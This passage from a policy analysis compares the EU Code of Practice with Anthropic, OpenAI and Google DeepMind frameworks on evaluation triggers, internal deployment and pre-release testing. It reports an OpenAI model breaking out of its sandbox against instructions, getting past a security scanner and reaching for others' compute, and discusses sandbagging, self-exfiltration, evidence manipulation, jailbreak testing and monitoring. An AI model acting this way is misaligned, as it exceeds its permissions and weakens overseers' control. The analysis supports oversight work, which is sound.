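For k = 2 the formula gives 5.6, for k = 4 it gives 2.8, and for k = 6 it gives 2.2. The run therefore passes five doublings, two fourfold steps or two sixfold steps. If it takes 100 days at a constant speed, it uses 5 × 10²⁴ operations a day and the tests fall as follows:

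| Step | Tests due at (× 10²⁵ operations) | Day of the run | Share of total compute after the last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 | 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 | 36% |
| Fourfold | 4 and 16 | 8 and 32 | 68% |
| Sixfold | 6 and 36 | 12 and 72 | 28% |

The tests bunch near the start because each step takes longer than the one before. Under the fourfold rule, the company tests on days 8 and 32, then trains for another 68 days without a scheduled test. The sixfold rule does better late in the run, but only because of where the count begins. This bunching supports the second draft's advice to space milestones more closely towards the end. A limit of three months would have added one test at around day 90.

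For simplicity, the example counts from 10²⁵ operations, whereas a company would normally count from the last model it had tested thoroughly. It also uses raw compute instead of effective compute, which makes little difference within a single pre-training run if the training method stays the same, since both then grow at the same rate.

Growth from one model to the next can look very different when measured in raw operations than in effective compute. Anthropic's current policy gives a hypothetical example in which a new model uses three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so its effective compute is nine times as large. The threefold increase in raw operations passes one doubling but no fourfold or sixfold step, while the ninefold increase in effective compute passes three doublings, one fourfold step and one sixfold step. A company that tested at fourfold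 or sixfold steps and counted only operations could therefore move to a much more capable model without having to test it. Effective compute avoids this problem but is harder for outsiders to check, because the developer has to estimate how much its own algorithms have improved.

Under the Code, the signatory must run the tests it has declared for this run. One company might test at every doubling. Another might test at the end of pre-training and of each later stage, so it would have no test due during the 100 days. Both could comply if they justified their choices as appropriate.

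A new signatory has four weeks to confirm its first Safety and Security Framework, so if it notified the Commission on the first day of the run, it would have until day 28 to confirm its trigger points. By then the run would have used 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, fourteen times the threshold, and passed three of the five doublings. The duty to assess risk applies from the first day, but until the framework is final, there may be no declared schedule to hold the company to.

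### Flexible triggers or fixed ones

Much of the case for flexible triggers rests on how developers now improve their models. If the company in the example adds a stage of reinforcement learning that uses another 5 × 10²⁵ operations, total compute rises by only 10%. That is too little to set off even a trigger set at a doubling of compute, although the model may learn to work through a long hacking task during this stage. A trigger at the end of each stage would require a test at that point. Giving the model internet access or more time to think uses no training compute, so a rule based on training compute would never require a test for either.

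Anthropic's complaint about rushed tests also raises a practical problem. Testers need time to find the prompts, tools and fine-tuning that bring out what a model can do, and a team with a deadline every three months may repeat old tests instead of building better ones. If those tests understate the model's abilities, the developer could be falsely reassured even when it runs them on time.

These arguments are stronger against a rule based only on compute than against fixed intervals. The early company policies already combined a compute step with a time limit or another trigger, because their writers knew that a compute trigger alone would miss some gains. Also, the complaint about rushed work concerned Anthropic's main rounds of testing. The Code separates quick tests from full assessments, and a company that automates its quick tests can run them every week without taking much time from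 the people who design the full assessments. A minimum frequency for the quick tests would have added little work for signatories.

The separation has its own weakness. Before release, a signatory decides whether to escalate to a full assessment largely on the basis of its lighter-touch evaluations, which do not have to meet the standards for elicitation. Anthropic's 2024 review showed that even a comprehensive round could leave out basic techniques. A checkpoint from the middle of pre-training is especially easy to underestimate because it has not yet learned to follow instructions well. Its low score may reflect the test more than the model's capabilities, but no full assessment would follow. Signatories can compensate by escalating at a score well below any tier, much as Anthropic's sixfold buffer was supposed to work, but the Code does not set such a margin for the lighter tests.

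One argument for fixed intervals is that developers who choose their own trigger points have a reason to choose few, since every test takes staff time and a bad result may delay a valuable product. They also have a reason to place them where bad results are unlikely. A common minimum would limit that temptation and let a regulator compare companies.

Fixed numbers are also easier to check. Anthropic could report that it was three days late because its policy set a limit of three months. If its policy had required testing only "regularly" or at "appropriate" points, Anthropic would have had no lapse to disclose. The Code lets signatories declare either precise or vague trigger points, so they can choose whether to be held accountable in this way.

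A rule that set a minimum interval for quick tests and added triggers for new training stages, tools and users would address most of the objections on both sides. The third draft contained nearly all the parts of this rule, but its compute step remained optional. The final version kept the additional triggers but did not include the minimum interval.

### What signatories have published

Outsiders can judge a company's trigger points only if the company publishes them. The Code requires signatories to publish a summary of their Safety and Security Framework only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and a summary can easily leave out details of the testing schedule.

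Under OpenAI's public Frontier Governance Framework, the release of an updated model or a material change in risk can prompt a quick evaluation, but the framework gives no numerical threshold. Because an update is released after it has been trained, the release trigger also does little to show when OpenAI tests models during training.

A fuller list comes from METR, which wrote a template for a hypothetical developer. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) starts risk assessment with pre-training and proposes lighter-touch evaluations at the following points:

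- each twofold increase in effective compute;
- the end of each phase of training after pre-training;
- before new teams get access to the model;
- before the model gets new tools or other abilities;
- before the company uses it to run significant internal operations;
- when it shows new capabilities on benchmarks.

In the fifty-fold run, the doublings of compute alone would trigger five tests, and the other triggers would cover changes that compute doesn't measure. Each time, the developer would work out which risk tier the model had reached and put the matching safeguards in place.

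METR cautions that it does not consider the template state of the art, and no company has to follow it. The template also has only a bracketed instruction to add a justification where the developer should explain why it chose these trigger points, which is the hardest part. The Code requires that explanation, and the AI Office would need it to judge whether a signatory is being careful enough if it tests at every doubling, or if it waits until the end of pre-training.

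## Assessment before a model is used inside the company

Employees usually get a new model before customers do, sometimes months before. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. In late July, the company was still restricting its own staff's access to the model, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In August, Anthropic revealed that it had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026).

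Release matters most for risks that come from outsiders, such as a customer who wants help with a biological weapon. Before release, that person would have to steal the model or work for the developer. Sabotage by the model itself does not depend on release. In its current policy, Anthropic expects this risk to arise first inside major AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety.

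A model can also speed up AI research without being released. If it speeds up research enough, models may gain other dangerous abilities before anyone has safeguards for them. Anthropic's threshold for this risk is met if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. In August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

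Internal use can also weaken a later assessment. Employees may use a new model to write safety tests or analyse their results, so some of the evidence at release may come from the model being assessed. Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers consider whether AI systems have manipulated key evidence. A developer that assesses a model before giving it such work can rely on evidence that the model did not help to produce.

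### Internal use in the Code

Several parts of the Code apply at this stage. Its recitals call for risk management throughout a model's life, including development before release, and its glossary defines "use" to cover use by the signatory or by others. In its Safety and Security Framework, a signatory must take into account the models it is developing and using, as well as those it sells. Every signatory must also assess the risk of losing control of a model, and the Code lists a model's ability to create or improve other AI models as one possible cause.

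The deadline for the full assessment is nevertheless tied to release. The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires a full assessment "at least before placing the model on the market", and another if later changes undermine it. A signatory may do it earlier, but one that finishes a week before release has met this deadline, even if thousands of employees have already used the model for months.

Measure 4.2 makes the position less clear. It allows a signatory to proceed with the development, release or use of a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Read strictly, the measure requires that determination before the signatory's staff start to use the model. The determination has to draw on risk identification and analysis, including model evaluations, so most of the full assessment would have to be done before internal use begins.

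But the same sentence covers development, and nobody can evaluate a model before training it. A more workable reading is that the signatory needs a reasoned judgement at each stage, based on the evidence available by then. The Code's recital on proportionality supports this reading, since it ties how much scrutiny is needed to the risks at each point in the lifecycle. It is still unclear how much evidence a company needs before it gives a model to its engineers.

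The Code does not require a trigger point at the start of internal use. Its monitoring duty does not apply at that stage either, because the glossary defines post-market monitoring as starting at release. A company could therefore give a model to its whole workforce without any specific duty under the Code to monitor how the model behaves in that use.

Security rules do apply from the start, because signatories must protect a model throughout its life. The Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models as well as disgruntled employees, and it mentions self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own parameters out of secure storage.

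The AI Office learns about internal use mainly from the Model Report, which is due by the time of release. The report must describe how the signatory has used the model and expects to use it, including for developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim version must justify the decision to proceed and cover material changes in the risk landscape, but it can leave out the description of use, so the AI Office might not receive that description until up to three weeks after release.

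Some information could reach the AI Office sooner. Signatories must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, and they must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. The Model Report for an older model must also outline how the signatory plans to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. This outline could give the AI Office a first, general indication that the company is using an unreleased model internally.

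### Models that never reach the market

A company could keep its most capable model for its own use and sell only weaker ones. It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the model it keeps. The Code's coverage depends on the Act's, because the Code concerns general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, as the Act defines them. Its broad definition of "use" does not extend the Code to models outside the Act.

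The argument turns mainly on four passages:

- Article 2(6) excludes AI models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before it enters the market or goes into service.
- Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose AI models, leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before release.
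- Recital 97 exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes. These processes must not be essential to a product or service for third parties, and they must not affect people's rights.

On one reading of the Act, a model that stays inside the company needs no assessment, because the Act focuses on providers that place a model on the EU market. For AI systems, Article 2 also covers providers that put them into service, which includes supplying a system for their own use in the EU. The argument is that the legislators knew how to regulate a company's use of its own technology and did so only for systems. Articles 2(8) and 3(63) also support this reading.

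The opposing argument is based on what employees do with the model. If they use it to write production code or handle customers' data, they are using it for ordinary business, which goes beyond research, development and prototyping. For the same reason, the company did not put the model into service solely for scientific research.

Recital 97 also supports this case, because it counts a model as placed on the market when the provider builds its own model into an AI system and puts that system into service. A coding agent that engineers use in a company's Dublin office could be such a system. The exemption for internal processes applies only if both its conditions hold, and a company whose model writes most of the code for a product it sells in Europe would struggle to describe that work as inessential. Article 55's reference to development and use supports the same conclusion.

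Both readings have weaknesses. The broader one relies heavily on a recital, which can help interpret an article but cannot extend its scope. It also needs a connection to the EU, which is hard to find if only staff in California use the model and the model contributes nothing to a European product.

If Article 2(8) has its widest possible meaning, the narrower reading goes too far, because it would also suspend the duties for models that a company intends to sell, including the early duty to notify the Commission. Recital 114 calls for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", which makes little sense if the Act has no effect before then. A defender of the narrower reading could reply that the duties take effect at release, so the developer must have done the work by that day, but the regulator cannot object before it.

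The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the large pre-training run as the start of a model's lifecycle. This rules out the widest version of the exclusion, at least for models intended for the market. Following recital 97, the guidelines also list, among their examples of placing a model on the market, using it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

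Under that approach, the Act probably doesn't cover a model that only runs scientific experiments, but probably does cover one that writes and maintains a European product. The hardest cases are models that generate training data for a product or do research towards the next product. These uses also matter most for automated AI research.

The dispute matters less when a company has released another version of the same model, because the Code's references to a model generally include its most advanced versions and those with few or no safeguards. If a company sells one version and keeps a stronger one from the same pre-training run, the assessment should normally cover both. The uncertainty mainly concerns new models from new pre-training runs.

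### Company rules before internal use

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to some models that the company never releases. Its testing scope, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary from April 2025, includes "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the capability frontier. The commentary welcomes this and notes that the previous version of the framework had only one sentence on misalignment, the problem of a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend.

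The required safeguards cover less than the tests do. On the commentary's reading, a High rating in cybersecurity probably requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, while a High rating in AI self-improvement requires only security controls. This gap is odd because developers have the most reason to use a model internally when it is good at AI research.

The commentary also criticised the standard of proof. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI can choose among several kinds of evidence to show this, including tests of the model's behaviour. A model that misbehaved only rarely could pass those tests and still cause serious harm later.

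OpenAI's public summary of its framework for the Code is more cautious about scope. It applies the risk assessment to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The summary says that a model with acceptable remaining risk may be approved for continued development and internal use, which is close to Measure 4.2. But it doesn't explain which internal models the assessment covers, so OpenAI has considerable discretion to decide.

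OpenAI has since proposed written safety arguments at an even earlier stage. In September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those that aviation and nuclear power companies make. OpenAI was still writing the framework to put this into practice. For internal deployment, its November account of risk management calls for alignment tests and close monitoring of the model's behaviour.

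Google DeepMind has a more direct rule for one category of risk. The company already reviewed a safety case, or argument about safety, before releasing a model that had reached a relevant Critical Capability Level. In 2025, it announced version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which extended this advance review to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach the levels for machine-learning research and development.

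Anthropic's policy, by contrast, requires no specific test or review before employees start using a new model. It makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving relevant development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a review before internal deployment, so the company's practice is stricter than its policy, but it could drop the review without changing the policy.

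OpenAI and Google DeepMind both limit their rules with terms such as "large-scale" or "significant". Some limit is necessary because researchers have to run a model to test it. But use of a model often spreads gradually, from a few researchers to a team and then to the whole company. Unless the developer defines the limit in advance, for example as a number of users or a level of access to company systems, wide internal use can begin without anyone deciding that the limit has been reached.

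### Company rules after internal use begins

Anthropic has the clearest deadline at this stage. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The rule covers risks from misalignment in high-stakes settings and from automated research. It does not cover risks from biological and chemical weapons, which fall under a similar rule for public releases.

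The 30 days start when the company makes its determination, not when employees start using the model. Suppose employees start using a model on 1 March 2027, the company makes its determination on 10 April, and it releases the model on 1 July. The analysis is due by 10 May, 70 days after internal use began and 52 days before the Code's Model Report is due. The policy sets no deadline for deciding whether a model poses greater risks, so the company could instead make the determination in June, and the two documents could then appear at about the same time.

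In its periodic Risk Reports, Anthropic must also discuss any decision since the previous report to deploy a riskier model internally, and consider whether the decision still looks reasonable given new information. Riskier models include, at a minimum, any that the company is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

These publications can contain unwelcome findings. In an April 2026 analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and concluded that it had to speed up its work on mitigations. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz considered some of Anthropic's disclosures alarming and noted that the company did not have to make them.

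OpenAI's recent rules concentrate on monitoring. In August 2026, it extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its model Sol. It also monitors every other use of Astra that involves tools. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass possible problems to more powerful systems. If a likely breach of a critical security boundary sets off an alert, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

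OpenAI has no fixed deadline like Anthropic's, but it has sometimes reported much faster. It published its preliminary finding about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after reaching it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate to the office. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

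California's law also requires a large developer's published framework to explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI's public summary uses almost the same words as the law to describe which internal models the company assesses, so the law may explain that part of the document better than the Code does.

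| Rules | Before internal use | After internal use begins |
|---|---|---|
| The Code | A judgement that risks are acceptable, with no set tests; a lighter-touch evaluation if the signatory chose a trigger point here | Description of internal use in the Model Report, due at release |
| Anthropic | Approval of relevant decisions; a review in practice, which the policy does not require | Public analysis within 30 days of determining that risks are significantly greater |
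| OpenAI | Tests of significant internal agents; some safeguards before large-scale use | Close monitoring; no fixed reporting deadline |
| Google DeepMind | Safety case review before large-scale use, for models at certain research levels | No comparable deadline in the version 3.0 announcement |
| California | Review as part of the decision to use a model extensively | Summary of any risk assessment to the state, normally every three months |

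A Californian regulator could therefore learn about the risks of an internal model well before the AI Office does, even if the company plans to sell the same model in Europe. The Californian duty also avoids the dispute over models that never reach the market, because it applies to internal use itself.

### What OpenAI found in internal use

Testing before internal use can still miss serious problems. The OpenAI model that worked on the Erdős conjecture could pursue a task for very long periods without human help. OpenAI gave staff limited access to the model and monitored it. When the model met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught this pattern.

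In one case, OpenAI told the model to post an experiment's results only to the company's Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asked participants to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. After about an hour, the model found a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and made a public submission. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and later used it. In another case, the model got past a security scanner while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem.

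OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole session, because a series of steps can have a forbidden result even when each step looks acceptable. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. It judged what they still missed to be of low severity, though in one case the model had tried without good reason to reach other employees' computing resources. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

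This is the company's own account, without figures for how often the failures occurred, and the replays covered only a small set of cases. Still, there is a simple statistical reason to expect internal use to uncover problems that tests miss. If each session has a probability p of showing a failure, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent sessions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a failure occurs in one of every 1,000 long sessions, a company that runs 200 test sessions has an 18% chance of seeing it. Over 5,000 sessions of ordinary work, the chance that it occurs at least once is more than 99%. Tests that are shorter or simpler than real work are even less likely to reveal failures, because some may never occur in them.

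So if the Code had required a full assessment before internal use, the assessment might well have missed this problem too. An advantage of the Code's later deadline is that an assessment closer to release can use what employees have learned, and the Code requires signatories to take serious incidents and near misses into account when they identify risks. But this advantage depends on the company limiting early access and watching closely, and the Code doesn't specifically require either during internal use.

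A rule that required a basic check before the first employees get access, then a small, monitored trial, and a second check before wide internal use would fit the evidence better. Signatories could write this into their Safety and Security Frameworks today, since trigger points can depend on user access. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggested a safety buffer, similar in purpose to the one in Anthropic's original policy, as another way to avoid relying on tests just before deployment.

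When OpenAI's model got past the scanner, it described what it was doing in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning. Monitored trials would be less reliable for a model that concealed a sabotage attempt, because the monitors would have much less evidence to find.

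## The full assessment before release

A signatory must complete a full assessment of its model before release. The tests must meet standards that do not apply to the lighter checks during training. Meeting those standards takes weeks, so the work has to begin well before the launch date. The signatory then decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable. The AI Office receives a report on that decision, but the release does not require its approval.

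### The four steps

The signatory first lists the ways the model could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and decides which of these risks are systemic. Four risks always count as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each systemic risk, the signatory then writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, such as a small group using the model's help to grow and release a pathogen.

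In the second step, the developer analyses each risk. It gathers evidence that doesn't depend on the model, for instance from research literature, incident databases and expert interviews. It also tests the model, partly through open-ended exploration that might reveal behaviour nobody thought to test for. It then works out how each scenario could unfold and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Samwald and colleagues accept estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", as well as numerical ranges.

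The third step is to decide whether the risks are acceptable, individually and overall. The signatory applies the criteria in its Safety and Security Framework and adds a safety margin. The margin has to allow for tests that understate the model's abilities, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that users get around. The Code leaves the size of the margin to the company. Suppose a company's third tier for cyberattacks starts at a score of 60% on a set of hacking exercises, and its new model scores 52%. If the company thinks better tools could add ten points, it should treat the model as having reached the third tier.

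If the signatory does not find the risks acceptable, the fourth step is to add safeguards and start again from the first step. The signatory can reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate. A new filter on hacking requests, for example, would not usually require repeating the virology tests. A quick automated test from the middle of training is less likely to be reusable, because it probably did not meet the standards for a full assessment.

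### The standards for testing

The most demanding standard is for elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques and at least match the skill of the attackers in their risk scenarios. They must also test the model under conditions similar to how people will use it. For example, a company that plans to sell the model as a coding agent with a web browser should give it similar tools during the tests.

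A capable model may look weak because it refuses to answer, so evaluators need access, where appropriate, to a version with as few safeguards as possible. Developers often call a version trained not to refuse "helpful-only". A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code requires signatories to minimise this risk too.

Even the number of attempts can change a result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hacking task each time it tries, and each attempt is independent. A test with one attempt will probably record a failure. With 12 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

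1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%,

and with 50 attempts it is over 99%. An attacker who can easily check whether an attack has worked can keep trying, so the results from repeated attempts are often closer to the real risk.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the elicitation methods eight developers reported for models on the market in 2025. OpenAI gave GPT-5 12 attempts at some hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reported a range of techniques for Claude Sonnet 4.5, including a helpful-only version in its tests on weapons. The institute found none reported for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Outsiders cannot tell whether a low score for one of these models means it lacks an ability or the company did not try hard to find it.

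Signatories must also test their safeguards. The more their decision depends on the safeguards, the more thorough the tests must be. If a model could help someone make a weapon and only a filter prevents this, the company needs strong evidence that the filter works against people trying to defeat it. Testers might write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, or fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. These tests can't begin until the safeguards exist, so they tend to happen close to release.

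The Code therefore requires that evaluation teams have enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix bugs, run the tests and analyse the results. It gives at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of a suitable period for most systemic risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum. A company could justify a shorter period for a familiar automated test, while a new laboratory study might need months. But a signatory that gave its testers five days for everything would need to explain why it departed from the published figure. The Code gives no such figure for tests during training.

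### Independent external evaluators

For each systemic risk, the signatory must normally have independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to its own staff. It must give them adequate access, information, time and other resources, so the example of 20 business days applies to them too. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience of testing models, and they must keep the company's information secure.

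An evaluator is independent if it doesn't depend on the signatory financially, operationally or through its management, and reaches its conclusions free from the signatory's control. The Code does not stop a signatory from paying an evaluator, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from that signatory would struggle to qualify.

The first draft of the Code gave the regulator a larger role. According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*, the draft listed the AI Office among the third parties that could test a model before deployment. In the final version, signatories are responsible for finding evaluators.

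There are two exceptions. The first is for models no riskier than one already assessed. The second is for signatories that looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint any. These signatories must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risks are acceptable, and explain in their Model Report how they met the conditions for the exception.

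The second exception is reasonable, since a company cannot hire experts if none exist or all are busy. But a company could also use it to avoid hiring evaluators, by offering terms that few would accept, such as restrictive confidentiality rules, and then reporting that its search had failed. The AI Office would need to look at the terms of the call as well as how long it stayed open.

### Similarly safe or safer models

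Developers often release models that are smaller, cheaper or only slightly different from the last one. The Code reduces the requirements for a "similarly safe or safer model", which the signatory compares with a "safe reference model".

A model can serve as the reference if it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report. A model that was on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025 can also serve, even if it never had that assessment. In either case, the signatory must know enough about the model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

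The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- the signatory foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant state-of-the-art benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences;
- nothing else known about the new model, such as weaker safeguards or access to new tools, suggests a material increase in risk.

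The comparison is separate for each systemic risk. An update that makes a model better at programming but no better at biology might be exempt from outside testing for biological risk and still need it for cyberattacks.

A model that qualifies for the exemption does not need external evaluators for that risk before release. If it qualifies more generally, the signatory can also skip the public summary of its Model Report and some later duties. The signatory must still give the AI Office a Model Report that shows how the model meets the exemption's conditions. The exemption therefore removes most of the wait for external evaluators, but the signatory must still assess a systemic-risk model before releasing it.

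One weakness is that small increases could add up. If each of five new models scores two points higher than the one before, the last scores ten points higher than the original reference model. The Code limits this by requiring a newer reference model to have completed the full assessment. It is less clear whether a model that relied on the exemption for part of its assessment meets this requirement. If the AI Office decided that it did, each model in the series could become the reference for the next.

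A reference model can also lose its status, for example after new evidence that it is dangerous. The signatory then has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. During that time, the newer model could stay on the market without any outside evaluation of the risk, unless another rule required the signatory to act sooner.

### The Model Report

The Model Report, due by release, must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must contain all the test results needed to understand the risks and explain how the company elicited the model's abilities. For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, so that the AI Office can see what the model did as well as its score. The company must also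 include any available reports from external evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still finish the full assessment before release, because it needs the assessment to justify its decision to release.

For up to three weeks, however, the AI Office might have the company's conclusion without the test results, the samples or the outside evaluators' reports, even though the model would already have customers. Samwald and colleagues do not explain how a company finds out whether the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith, so a cautious signatory would ask before relying on the delay.

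A signatory can meet the deadline by sending a report of several hundred pages on the morning of the launch, which leaves the AI Office little time to review it. The Code contains no waiting period, and if the Office does not respond, that counts as neither approval nor refusal. The Office can ask for more samples or use its powers under the AI Act later, but the company makes the initial decision about release.

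### A calendar for a June release

Suppose a signatory plans to release a model on Monday 7 June 2027. It uses the Code's example of 20 business days for evaluation and has to look for external evaluators through a public call of the same length. Ignoring public holidays, the latest dates are:

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday 12 April | The public call opens |
| Friday 7 May | The call closes |
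| Monday 10 May | Evaluation starts |
| Friday 4 June | Evaluation ends |
| Monday 7 June | Release; the full or interim Model Report is due |
| Monday 28 June | A delayed full Model Report is due |

Only the June dates follow from firm deadlines. A company with a similarly safe model would not need the evaluator. Other companies could skip the call if they already have an agreement with a suitable evaluator.

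The schedule is also too tight. The company would have one weekend to choose evaluators and sign contracts, and another to study the results and decide whether to release the model. If it allowed two weeks for the contracts and one for the decision, the call for evaluators would have to open on 22 March, eleven weeks before release.

A bad result would add more time. Under the longer plan, testing ends on Friday 28 May. If the company then found it needed a stronger safeguard, took two weeks to build it, two to test it and one to decide, it could release the model on 5 July, four weeks late. A company that has announced a launch date would be under pressure to shorten the second round of tests. It can reduce that pressure by testing a nearly finished version earlier, as long as it checks that later training hasn't made the results out of date.

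### How companies review a model before release

OpenAI's internal process follows much the same order as the Code's. Under its Preparedness Framework, every covered model goes through automated "scalable evaluations" before deployment. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert testers or laboratory work.

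If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It describes the ways severe harm could occur, which safeguard addresses each one, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a committee of the board.

OpenAI's framework sets no minimum time for any of this. It provides for outside testing of a model's abilities only if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". OpenAI's public summary of its document for the Code also says only that OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators, whereas the Code requires external evaluation unless an exception applies. The full document, which the AI Office receives, could be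 stricter than the summary.

The summary also shows that OpenAI currently estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not from manipulation. OpenAI has a serious argument for relying on later monitoring instead, since a model's answers in a test may reveal little about an influence campaign that involves thousands of accounts. But the Code requires an estimate for this risk too. A rough estimate in words, with a wide safety margin, would meet the requirement better than none.

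Google DeepMind conducts its main review before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a "critical capability assessment". Staff use early-warning tests to see how close the model is to each tracked or critical level. If the model has reached none of them, the company considers the risk acceptable. If it has reached one, the company develops safeguards and assesses the remaining risk, including a safety case if the level is critical. An internal governance body must find that risk acceptable before release. The company may skip the capability assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance body agrees.

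Google DeepMind involves outside parties where it considers this appropriate. Like OpenAI, it also considers models that other companies have already released. If one of them is as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. That may be correct for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. The Code lets signatories study the capabilities of other models, but it does not specify whether a model's risks can be acceptable because another company's model is already dangerous.

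Anthropic has moved away from a report tied to each model. Its October 2024 policy introduced Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports, and required it to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the relevant thresholds. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic also promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the Claude Opus 4.6 report on 10 February 2026.

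Two weeks later, the rewritten policy replaced these reports with Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each release. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis at a model's release only if it determines that the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

If Anthropic published a Risk Report on 1 March and released a slightly better model on 1 May, its policy would require no separate analysis, and the next Risk Report might not appear until 1 September. Under the Code, the Model Report for the new model would be due on 1 May. In practice, Anthropic also publishes system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards, but its policy does not require one before release.

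An advantage of the change is that a report covering all of a company's models can examine how the company's safeguards work together. Anthropic also says it wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards. But customers and regulators can no longer rely on getting a new risk analysis with every new model.

Anthropic's policy does not require outsiders to test a model before release either. It requires an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. GovAI calls the first condition a very high bar. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request a review. The reviewers comment on the company's evidence and reasoning. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of sending them the report, and the model may already be on the market by then.

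| Rules | Minimum testing time | Outside testers before release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | None; 20 business days as an example | Required, with two exceptions | The signatory |
| OpenAI | None | If OpenAI thinks them warranted, and if available and feasible | Company leadership |
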